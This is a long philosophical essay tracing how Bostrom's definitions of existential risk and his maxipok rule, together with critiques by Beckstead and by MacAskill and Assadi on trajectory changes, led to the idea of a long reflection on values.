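# Maxipok, astronomical waste and safety before speed as precursors of the long reflection

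## Background: existential risk and the idea of deciding about values later

A civilization that may soon be able to shape its whole future must choose whether to decide what that future is for before it starts building or along the way. Its new powers would include settling other star systems, redesigning human biology and making new kinds of minds, and some uses of these powers could not be undone. One proposal, the long reflection, is that humanity should first make itself safe, then spend a very long time working out what is good, and only after that do anything irreversible.

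Philosophers began to argue publicly for the long reflection around 2018, but much of the reasoning behind it is older. Between 2001 and 2013 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, started from the idea of existential risk and argued that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximize the chance of an okay outcome (a rule he called maxipok), accept delay where it improves safety, and keep options open while people remain unsure what is valuable.

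### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term "existential risk" by sorting risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. He split severity into "endurable" and "terminal". His examples of terminal outcomes for a single person include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison, which leaves the prisoner alive but takes away the life she might have had. An existential risk is a terminal risk for everyone at once, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

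The comparison with the prisoner explains why the definition covers more than extinction. A bloodless change of regime would qualify if it permanently closed off most of what humanity could become. On Bostrom's account, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would not qualify, and neither would a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover from either, though he added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable.

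Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk was now one that threatens either to bring Earth-originating intelligent life to a "premature" end or to ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of developing in a desirable way. If either of these happens, it is called an existential catastrophe.

The word "premature" is new and means before technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when its capabilities come close to the feasible maximum in economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom supposed that such a civilization could send self-replicating probes to other stars, alter its own biology and run minds on computers. It need not do any of these things, so long as it could do them quickly and easily. A species that reaches technological maturity, makes good use of it for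 aeons and dies out when the universe runs out of usable energy has not suffered an existential catastrophe.

Both versions refer to Earth-originating intelligent life, which Bostrom did not limit to *Homo sapiens*. It might be good if our descendants changed so much that biologists would class them as another species, and permanently forbidding such a change might be a catastrophe.

In 2002 he sorted the possible disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The classes of 2013 have plainer names:

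| Class | What happens | An example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Someone releases an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilization collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that secures only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put it right | Machines without consciousness replace the beings who had it |
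| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A hostile extraterrestrial civilization attacks |

An observer with no moral opinions could recognize extinction or stagnation, but recognizing flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a judgement about what is worth having. A rich and busy world of unconscious machines, for example, is a disaster only if what matters is consciousness or something that requires it. Bostrom accepted this and wrote that existential risk is partly an evaluative notion.

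Any plan to get safe first and settle values afterwards faces a problem, because nobody can list every danger without some view of what counts as a loss. But Bostrom pointed out that some cases are not controversial, such as a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. People with very different values could agree to avoid that. They would agree less readily about a future of vast, placid contentment with no art in it.

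### Expected value

Bostrom's case for giving existential risk priority is based on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a health ministry might be able to afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second has a 10 percent chance of saving 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of saving nobody. The second programme's expected value is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 lives, so a ministry that goes by expected value will choose it, even though it will probably fail.

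If we replace the 5,000 with the whole future, even a tiny probability matters. For his most cautious estimate in 2013, Bostrom assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At roughly a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ expected lives, or a hundred million.

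Bostrom treated the probabilities in such calculations as the degrees of belief a reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. An empty cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. The probabilities cannot be frequencies, because there is no record of past existential catastrophes to count. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but he gave no time frame. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the century were fairly typical among people who had looked into it, and conceded that these relied heavily on subjective judgement.

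The multiplication itself is also open to doubt. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, the founding plan of an Oxford institute that studies how to do the most good, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) assumed that priorities should ultimately depend on expected value. But they listed as an unsolved problem whether this rule still holds for very small probabilities of very large amounts of value, as in the calculation with 10⁻⁸ and 10¹⁶. Bostrom mentioned the same difficulty in a footnote and set it aside.

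### Whose loss, and who decides what counts as one

The 10¹⁶ lives count toward the total only if people who do not yet exist matter. On the impersonal view, possible future people matter, so it is a loss if they never exist. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters. Extinction is then bad because of its effect on actual lives, as Bostrom explained in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and the absence of later generations is no further loss.

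A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quoted in 2013, shows how the two views differ. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1 percent could continue a history that has hardly begun. A person-affecting view gives much less support to his judgment, because the second war kills comparatively few more people than the first.

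The disagreement about whose lives count reflects a more general moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is valuable or right rather than about facts. Bostrom gives the example of an event that reduces biodiversity but that everyone knows for certain has no effect on humans or any other creature that matters morally. Someone who knows all the facts may still be unsure whether anything bad has happened, because they may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake.

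People in the past have been confident in moral views that now seem seriously wrong. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, the introduction to a podcast interview, give the example of Immanuel Kant. Kant thought about ethics for a living and argued early for universal democracy and international cooperation, yet he denied women any place in civil society. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to make no moral errors that serious.

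Errors do limited damage if later people can correct them, so writers who worry about moral uncertainty also worry about lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world at a time when surveillance or mind control can protect its government against any revolt. He also imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human level, and uses it to impose the group's peculiar values on everything that follows. According to the notes to a later interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, more familiar wrongs could also become permanent, since a bad practice that people fail to eliminate now "may be with us forever".

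Lock-in can be good, as a permanent end to slavery would be. But people under moral uncertainty cannot always tell whether the lock-in they are causing is good or harmful, and by the time they could tell, it would be too late to reverse it.

### The long reflection

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) stated the idea of the long reflection most compactly in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*. They described it as a long period, "perhaps tens of thousands of years", that human civilization devotes to "working out what is ultimately of value", possibly with better cognitive abilities than people have today. They suggested that such a period might be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to try to spread to the stars. They did not recommend a long reflection, but asked whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation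 that warrants one, and how to carry it out.

The long reflection has no agreed length. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), collects proposals in its *Long reflection* entry. They range from the philosopher Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the "thousands or millions of years" proposed by Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong. MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years, which is a tenth of one percent of the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable.

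The texts came out in this order:

- 2001 to 2002: Bostrom wrote the first version of "Existential Risks" in 2001 and published the paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002. He defined existential risk there and stated maxipok.
- 2003: Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in the journal *Utilitas*, on what humanity loses by delay and why safety should still come before speed.
- 2013: Bostrom published "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" in *Global Policy*, with the revised definition and an argument for keeping options open under moral uncertainty.
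- 2018 to 2020: MacAskill argued for the long reflection in the January 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, the wording of Greaves and colleagues followed in February 2019, and Ord took up the idea in his book *The Precipice* in March 2020.

In December 2017, Greaves and MacAskill described the long reflection in their agenda and credited it to "a number of people in EA" (effective altruism). So people were discussing the idea before anyone defended it at length, and for a while it stayed mostly in conversation. In *Quotes about the long reflection*, posted the day Ord's book came out, Aird (2020) collected the passages that a search could find and remarked on how few public sources there were.

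None of Bostrom's three papers uses the phrase "long reflection". He came closest in a 2013 footnote, where he urged continued philosophical deliberation and the avoidance of irrevocable mistakes in the meantime, but did not mention a separate period for deliberation or how long it should last. The historical question is therefore what his arguments about existential risk and delay implied about settling values later. They do not automatically imply that values should be settled later. Someone certain that happiness is the only good could accept all of them and still start filling the galaxy with happy minds as soon as humanity was safe.

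## Maxipok: what the rule says and what counts as an okay outcome

In 2002 Bostrom stated maxipok as "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", and defined an okay outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". His 2013 version differs only in using "OK" for "okay" and "catastrophe" for "disaster".

Bostrom became more explicit about when the rule applies. In 2002 he offered it as a rule of thumb for "moral action", and in 2013 he narrowed this to "impersonal moral action", which people take out of concern for humankind as a whole rather than for anyone in particular. A father who spends his savings on his daughter's operation instead of asteroid detection has not broken maxipok, because he is not acting impersonally.

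Bostrom also said both times that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. But he thought this end could override the usual respect for national sovereignty. In 2002 he imagined a state that insists on developing self-replicating nanotechnology without regulation, when nobody can defend against it. If persuasion fails, he argued, other states may use force to prevent humanity's destruction. He added that they should use no more force than necessary and might owe the population compensation.

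Bostrom's case for the rule is that a catastrophe would be an enormous loss and that altruism is scarce. He wrote in 2013 that the desire to help humanity in general is too rare for us to "fritter it away" on "feel-good projects". He had explained in 2002 why such projects are tempting. Existential risks are abstract and do not yet make any living creature suffer, so working on them is less emotionally rewarding than helping someone visibly in need. Maxipok is meant to correct for this by giving donors one question to ask of every project.

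The question can be very hard to answer. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would raise or lower total existential risk, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the billion lives. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) doubt that anyone can predict such effects well enough to separate existential catastrophes from other global ones. Forecasters struggle to predict national income a year ahead. If a pandemic can start a chain of events that ends in permanent collapse, ordinary pandemic relief may raise the chance of an okay outcome, and a donor who dismissed it as a feel-good project would have misapplied the rule.

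### Maximin and expected value

Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom distinguished them with an example from physics. A vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. Nobody can rule this out, so every policy could end in extinction. Someone following maximin can therefore compare policies only by how much good they do before then, and should, as Bostrom put it, "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

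Maxipok also differs from maximizing expected value. Suppose people fear engineered diseases and have three policies to choose from. The numbers below are invented, with 100 as the value of the future if the treaty works. The value in a catastrophe comes from what people enjoy before it happens.

| Policy | Chance of an okay outcome | Value if okay | Value if catastrophe | Expected value | Which rule favours it |
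|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government with close surveillance | 99% | 90 | 0 | 89.1 | Maxipok |
| Treaty between independent states | 97% | 100 | 1 | 97.03 | Expected value |
| No precautions, with the money spent on enjoyment | 80% | 100 | 2 | 80.4 | Maximin |

The treaty's expected value is 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 1 = 97.03. The world government is two percentage points safer, but it lowers the value of every surviving future by a tenth. Under maxipok that loss does not count, because a future worth 90 out of 100 is still okay. If the loss were less than about 2 percent, the world government would have the higher expected value too, since 0.99 × 98.01 is roughly 97.03.

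*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a similar case. A world government removes a 1 percent chance that terrorists kill everyone, but permanently lowers the value of civilization by 5 percent. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the world government and 99 without it. The paper uses this case to object that maxipok ignores differences among surviving futures.

Maxipok and expected value always agree if every okay outcome has the value 1 and every catastrophe has the value 0. The expected value of the world government is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is its chance of an okay outcome. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* proves a more general result about people who obey the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. Their choices can be described equally well as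 maximizing expected utility or as maximizing the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

So it is not irrational to maximize a probability. But the choice to value every okay outcome at 1 and every other outcome at 0 needs defending, because it treats a mediocre future and a magnificent one as equally good. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that "given certain assumptions" the problem of choosing rightly simplifies to following maxipok. The simplification is harmless if okay futures differ much less in value from each other than from catastrophe, or if present actions cannot affect which okay future comes about.

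### A kind of satisficing

In 2002 Bostrom called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", without saying why. The economist Herbert Simon had introduced satisficing in 1955 as a more realistic account of how people decide. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs explain in *Satisficing* (2022) that a satisficer looks for an option that meets an aspiration level, the minimum he will accept, rather than the best one. A house buyer might take the first house he sees that has three bedrooms and is within his budget. Simon suggested that a satisficer need only rate options as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

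Maxipok uses the same two-valued scale and sets the aspiration level at avoiding existential catastrophe. But an ordinary satisficer would also stop at the first policy that was safe enough, perhaps one with a 95 percent chance of an okay outcome. Someone following maxipok keeps looking, and will give up a 97 percent chance for a 99 percent one. The rule satisfices about outcomes but maximizes the probability of an okay one, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote "a kind of".

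Simon also let people adjust their aspirations, so a buyer who finds no three-bedroom house may settle for two bedrooms. In maxipok, the definition of existential catastrophe fixes the standard, so a government facing terrible odds cannot count a few thousand survivors in bunkers, with no hope of recovery, as an okay outcome.

Maxipok appeals to people who disagree about values because of its satisficing structure. They need only decide which futures fall short of an okay outcome, whereas maximizing the value of the future would require them to compare every possible future with every other.

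### What "okay" excludes

In 2002, Bostrom distinguished okay outcomes from four kinds of existential disaster, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. He judged outcomes against posthumanity, a society of beings whose technology has given them much longer lives and much greater mental and physical capacities than ours.

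| Class of 2002 | What happens | Examples from Bostrom | Nearest class of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war, or a badly programmed superintelligence | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Civilization collapses after using up the resources it would need to rebuild | Permanent stagnation |
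| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives, but it is an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind, running on a computer, outgrows everyone else and imposes its preferences | Flawed realization |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses what we value | Competition favours beings who care about none of it | Flawed realization or subsequent ruination |

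By 2013 Bostrom had replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, which depends on what a civilization can do rather than on how its members have changed. A society that had every feasible technology but permanently forbade its members to enhance themselves would have counted as a crunch in 2002. Under the later scheme it would not count as stagnation, because the society has the capability, though Bostrom allowed that such a ban might be a catastrophe for another reason.

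He also subdivided the classes. Stagnation can be a collapse with no recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or a plateau far below maturity. A flawed realization can be "unconsummated", when a civilization never puts its technology to good use, or "ephemeral", when it starts well but is set up in a way that is bound to fail. The new scheme split the old category of "whimpers". Ruinous competition became a form of ephemeral realization. Conquest by hostile aliens became a form of subsequent ruination, since the conquered civilization may have had good prospects.

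A realization is flawed only if it is both dismal and beyond repair, so a slow start does not make it flawed. A mature civilization begins with one planet and perhaps some of its neighbours. Bostrom reckoned that, because nothing travels faster than light, such a civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually have. He therefore warned against judging a civilization by how much value it produces soon after maturity. One that produced little in its first million years could still be on course for an okay outcome.

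An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. One of the "shrieks" Bostrom described in 2002 is an intolerant world government, perhaps founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that becomes stable and decides to realize only a very small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a similar case, in which a totalitarian regime rules the world for thousands of years, with surveillance that makes rebellion impossible, until ash from a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. They date the catastrophe to the takeover, because from then on extinction was only a matter of time.

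Maxipok does not rule out world government. In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom described how a whimper could happen without one. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly. Hobbyists, his term for minds that spend some of their resources on play or art, would grow more slowly than minds that spend everything on growth. Unless somebody enforces property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists may die out. A society could protect them by taxing their competitors, but it would then fall behind societies that did not.

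The only way to prevent some catastrophes may be what Bostrom called a singleton, a single independent agency at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government. But a world government could also be a catastrophe itself, depending on what it valued and whether it could change its mind.

### The values inside the rule

Bostrom admitted in 2002 that people must settle some question of value to follow maxipok. He wrote, "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks."

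Bostrom gave the awkward example of a perfectly smooth transition to a posthuman future eighty years from now. If part of what makes such a future desirable is that people alive today get to live in it, the transition would be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died before it. Without that assumption, it would be a success. Bostrom called this a profound problem about value and did not try to solve it.

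In Bostrom's 2013 paper, only flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. In 2002, extinction required one too. Bostrom wrote then that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster, so his definition of a bang assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing. The 2013 paper drops this assumption and counts every premature extinction as a catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would call fairly benign. This makes extinction easier to identify, but it also means that a catastrophe is no longer bad by definition. Someone following maxipok might prevent an extinction that, on some moral views, would have been no loss.

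Later attempts to improve the definition have not removed the value judgements. Greaves (2023) surveyed the existing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and found that the only purely descriptive ones are limited to premature extinction, and she considered those too narrow. She leaned towards a version of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

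Greaves suggested that "large" could mean 90 percent, but that 50 percent would also be reasonable. A regime that destroys 70 percent of the expected value is then a catastrophe by the 50 percent standard and okay by the 90 percent standard. She accepted this because the concept itself is vague. The vagueness is a bigger problem for maxipok, because the rule counts an outcome just above the line as a complete success and one just below it as a complete failure.

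The possibility of recovery complicates the rule further. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined a totalitarian regime from which there is only a slight chance of escape. On their definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape and flourish, because most of the expected value was lost at the time. Combined with a literal reading of maxipok, that definition would mean that a history in which people escape and flourish is not okay. Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent avoids this result, but then nobody can be sure while the regime lasts whether a catastrophe has happened.

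Cremer and Kemp raise this problem for Ord's later plan, which is to make humanity safe first and then hold a long reflection on its potential. They argue that people have to identify dystopias to avoid them, so they cannot wait until the long reflection to work out what makes a society dystopian.

This is a good objection to the idea that humanity can become safe without making any value judgements, but a much weaker one to the idea that it can do so with only a few. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost no one would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. Because agreeing on humanity's potential is harder, they even suggest that researchers begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is more or less what maxipok requires.

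Maxipok is hard to apply to futures that only some people consider dismal. A transhumanist, who hopes that technology will take people beyond their biological limits, may see a slowdown in technical progress as a threat to everything worth having, while someone else may see it as a safety measure. Both could sincerely follow maxipok and work against each other.

### Two hard cases

Cremer and Kemp describe the first hard case, in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. We can also suppose that these people are happy. Under Bostrom's classification, this is a plateau, which is a form of permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to put such a world in the same category as near-term extinction by nuclear war.

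Bostrom put the static society there because, by his numbers, it would achieve barely more of what was possible than extinction would. It would contain 10¹⁶ lives, on his most cautious estimate. His lower estimate for biological humans spread through the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years of life, or 10³² lives of a century each. The static society would therefore achieve 10¹⁶ ÷ 10³² = 10⁻¹⁶ of what was possible, or one ten-thousandth of a trillionth.

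But the calculation works only on the impersonal view, and only if more good lives always make the future proportionately better. Someone who rejects either assumption may see nothing wrong with the static society. Even someone who accepts both should prefer a billion happy years to a nuclear war next week. Maxipok provides no basis for that preference, since neither outcome is okay, so anyone forced to choose between them would need another rule.

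Bostrom's verdict depends on the stagnation being permanent. A society that stops developing technology for ten thousand years but remains able to start again has not stagnated in his sense. He also thought a plateau becomes less likely to last the longer the period one considers, because something will eventually push the society up towards maturity or down towards collapse. His example of how one might last is a stable global regime that blocks further change. He counted the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are drugged, entertained and mostly content, as a crunch of this type.

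The other hard case is the rich world of unconscious machines. It passes every descriptive test, since the machines are intelligent, originated on Earth and have reached technological maturity. Bostrom nevertheless classed it as a flawed realization, because there would arguably be no one to enjoy the wealth.

Although this verdict openly relies on a value judgement, far more people would accept it than the verdict on the static society. People with very different moral views can agree that a universe in which nobody feels anything has gone badly wrong. A descriptive definition does not guarantee agreement, because people can all see that the static society has stopped short of maturity and still disagree about whether that matters.

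The agreement has limits. Greaves points out that a takeover by machines without feelings need not be a catastrophe if they go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Bostrom's milder versions of the case are harder to judge. In these, there might be far fewer conscious beings than there could have been, or they might be much less happy than they could have been, or very happy but missing some other crucial ingredient of a good future. People with different values will disagree about how much has to be missing before such a future is dismal.

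### What maxipok asks people to agree on

People who want to follow maxipok together have to agree on which futures would be dismal, at least in the cases likely to come up, but they don't have to agree on which future would be best. A Catholic may hope for a world of families and worship, and a hedonist for a galaxy full of pleasure. They can still work together to prevent engineered plagues and permanent tyranny, as long as neither considers the other's hoped-for future a catastrophe. If one of them does, the rule gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

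Maxipok also applies to the choice of values. Permanently committing the world to seriously mistaken values would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone agreed to it. Bostrom illustrated this in 2013 with a genie who grants humanity a single wish for its future. People who are unsure of their values therefore have a reason not to commit permanently to them early on.

That reason is weaker than it may look, because an early and permanent choice is not a catastrophe if the values are good, or even mediocre. A world government that locked in a pleasant, unambitious way of life worth half of what was possible might well count as an okay outcome, depending on where one draws the line. Once people are confident that the outcome will be okay, maxipok gives them no further reason to spend centuries finding out which okay outcome is best.

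## Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Maxipok treats all okay outcomes as equally good, which is harmless only if they hardly differ in value or if nobody alive today can affect which one happens. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead saw no good reason to assume either. He agreed with Bostrom that the future could be so large that our effects on it matter more than anything else we do, but he did not think it followed that reducing existential risk should come first.

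Beckstead wrote the argument out in steps. The future has astronomically great expected value, so maximizing humanity's long-term potential matters most. Some actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount. Therefore the best action depends mainly on how much each action reduces existential risk. The last step works only if nothing else improves the long-term future as effectively, and Bostrom had not shown that. He had argued that safety matters more than faster development, but there are other ways to improve the long-term future.

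Bostrom's own example of a tiny cut in existential risk was worth 10⁻⁸ of the whole future. A change in social norms that was sure to make the future one millionth better would be worth about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times as much. Both figures scale equally with the size of the future, so its size doesn't help in choosing between them. Beckstead granted that preventing extinction outright would be far better than such a change in norms. But the bigger problem is not always the better one to work on, because it may be harder to solve or already have plenty of people working on it.

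Beckstead used "the world's trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future unfolds, like a set of graphs of wealth, happiness and technology over time. Many achievements only speed things up. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. The United States Constitution is different, because its framers could easily have written another document, and the one they wrote is now hard to change. Beckstead called such lasting differences "trajectory changes" and included the prevention of an existential catastrophe as an extreme case. The term is clearer if it covers only the other cases, in which the future becomes better or worse without any change in the chance of existential catastrophe.

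Beckstead thought his version of the argument favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science or political systems. People can make a specific plan to stop an asteroid, but nobody could have predicted the effects of Jesus's life. The recommendation is weak, as Beckstead partly admitted when he said the size of such effects was extremely hard to estimate. If nobody can predict the effects, it is also hard to know whether they will be good.

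The follow-up, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, argues that trajectory changes should matter even to people who see no value in creating extra lives. It uses Parfit's case of a community that depletes its resources, so that two centuries later people begin to have a much lower quality of life, which lasts for many centuries. Depletion also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from it would never have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off. Yet the community clearly had a reason to conserve. Whatever explains that reason, it seems a hundred times stronger when a hundred times as many future people are affected. Even a small change in the quality of life would then matter enormously in a very large future.

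### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent Bostrom the argument before publishing it and printed Bostrom's reply below the post. Bostrom first teased him that anyone can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and the philosopher has "achieved perfect sterility". He also pointed out that maxipok already covers many trajectory changes, because becoming permanently locked into a radically suboptimal state is an existential catastrophe. Maxipok does not require direct methods like asteroid defence either, so a follower can support better schools if that is the best way to reduce the risk.

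He then said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if many roughly equally plausible futures lie in between. He thought extinction was quite dichotomous. He added that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would get ever closer to the best path open to them.

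If that is true, people today can largely leave values alone, because the survivors will eventually reach the right ones even if they don't start with them. But Bostrom reported this idea only as "a thought", without an argument, and in the same reply he conceded that differences in global values and coordination might make the long-term outcome better or worse by degrees. Beckstead answered that without high confidence in this convergence, we cannot conclude from the size of the future alone that reducing existential risk is better than other ways of improving the future.

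### Splitting an action's impact in two

In January 2026 William MacAskill and Guive Assadi made the disagreement more precise in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Four quantities matter:

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x.
- Pb is the same probability at the baseline.
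- Kx is the expected value of the future after action x, given that no existential catastrophe happens.
- Kb is the same expected value at the baseline.

If a catastrophe has value 0, the action is worth PxKx and the baseline PbKb. The difference between them, which is the action's overall impact, can be written as

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact. It is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value a surviving future would have had anyway. The second term, trajectory impact, is the change in the value of surviving futures, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

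Their strong world government, which removes this century's 1 percent risk of extinction from terrorists' bioweapons, costs civilization 5 percent of its value because it locks in authoritarian control and reduces cultural and moral diversity. With the value of an unharmed future set at 1, Px is 1, Pb is 0.99, Kx is 0.95 and Kb is 1:

| Part of the impact | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
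| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Overall impact | 0.01 − 0.05 | −0.04 |

Under Maxipok, only the first row counts, so the world government is the right choice. That would save the world "in a way that makes it worse", as MacAskill and Assadi write in *Against Maxipok*, their short summary of the paper.

Whether the world government is the better choice depends on the numbers. It would be better by 0.01 if the terrorists had a 6 percent chance of success. It would also be better if the 1 percent risk returned every century and only a world government could end it, because the chance of surviving six such centuries is 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent. The case therefore shows that an action can make the world safer and still be a mistake, but it is not a general argument against world government.

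MacAskill and Assadi argue against a modest form of maxipok, which allows that trajectory impact is not always zero. On this view, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also very nearly near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. If this were true, people looking for the best actions could ignore any that did little to reduce existential risk.

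### Are futures all or nothing?

The claim would hold if futures were sharply divided in the way Bostrom described. Under this assumption, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or a very high value, whatever anyone does. If futures within each group also differ very little in value, the only way to do much good is to make a high-value future more likely.

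Dichotomy looks doubtful if we imagine a dictator with permanent control of the world. Depending on what he wanted, his society could be anywhere from nearly as good as possible to nearly as bad as possible. MacAskill and Assadi still consider three defences of the assumption.

The first is Bostrom's suggestion about convergence. They compare it to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or crashes, rather than stopping partway. Similarly, a civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might inevitably go on to achieve 90 percent.

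They reply that the dictator might learn what is good and not care. If he suspected that moral knowledge would change his aims, he could make sure he never acquired it. People in freer societies might also fail to discover what is good, or discover it only after earlier decisions had limited their options. Evolutionary pressure could push every civilization in one direction, but people who understood the pressure could cooperate to resist it.

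A more interesting version of the defence relies on wealth. Most people want things for themselves and also care at least a little about doing good. Their selfish desires level off as they get richer, but there is always more good to do. Suppose that once a woman has spent x dollars on herself, the next dollar adds 1,000/x to her satisfaction, while each dollar she spends on doing good adds 0.001. She will spend her first million dollars on herself and everything after that on doing good. With half a million dollars she gives nothing away, and with a billion she gives away 99.9 percent. If future people are rich enough, even weak moral motives could therefore determine how they use most of the universe.

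MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires never level off. Someone might want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, they can compete for wealth without limit. Generous people may also be mistaken about what is good, and spend their fortunes building temple after temple to their god. This last reply seems the strongest, because the argument from wealth only gives us reason to expect that people will spend money on what they believe is good.

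One commenter on the EA Forum version of *Against Maxipok* argued that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right, rather than advance a fixed cause, should come to similar moral views as they share evidence and arguments. By contrast, the commenter said, someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows have no such reason to converge. The commenter may be right about the first group, but people can agree and still be wrong. If every surviving civilization were bound to converge on the same mistake, focusing on survival might be reasonable because nobody today could change that outcome, but this would not be a reason to trust the survivors' values.

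### Bounded value and the best use of resources

The second defence is that a near-best future might be easy to achieve because there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi consider views on which the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)).

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of possible person i in that outcome, or 0 if the person never exists. The function f always rises with total wellbeing but levels off below an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, most civilizations that survive and do reasonably well will come close to it.

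This has some intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future with a hundred billion people living at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free. People and animals suffer little, and nature on Earth has been restored. MacAskill and Assadi would not trade a guarantee of that future for a 0.1 percent chance of an even better one and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction.

However, the limit has to fall in a fairly narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach but not so low that the present world has nearly reached it, since then a long future would add little. The view also makes the value of an action today depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, because their wellbeing is part of the total. If that total is already huge, anything humanity adds is so small by comparison that value rises almost in proportion to it, and people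 who accept a limit should behave much like people who do not.

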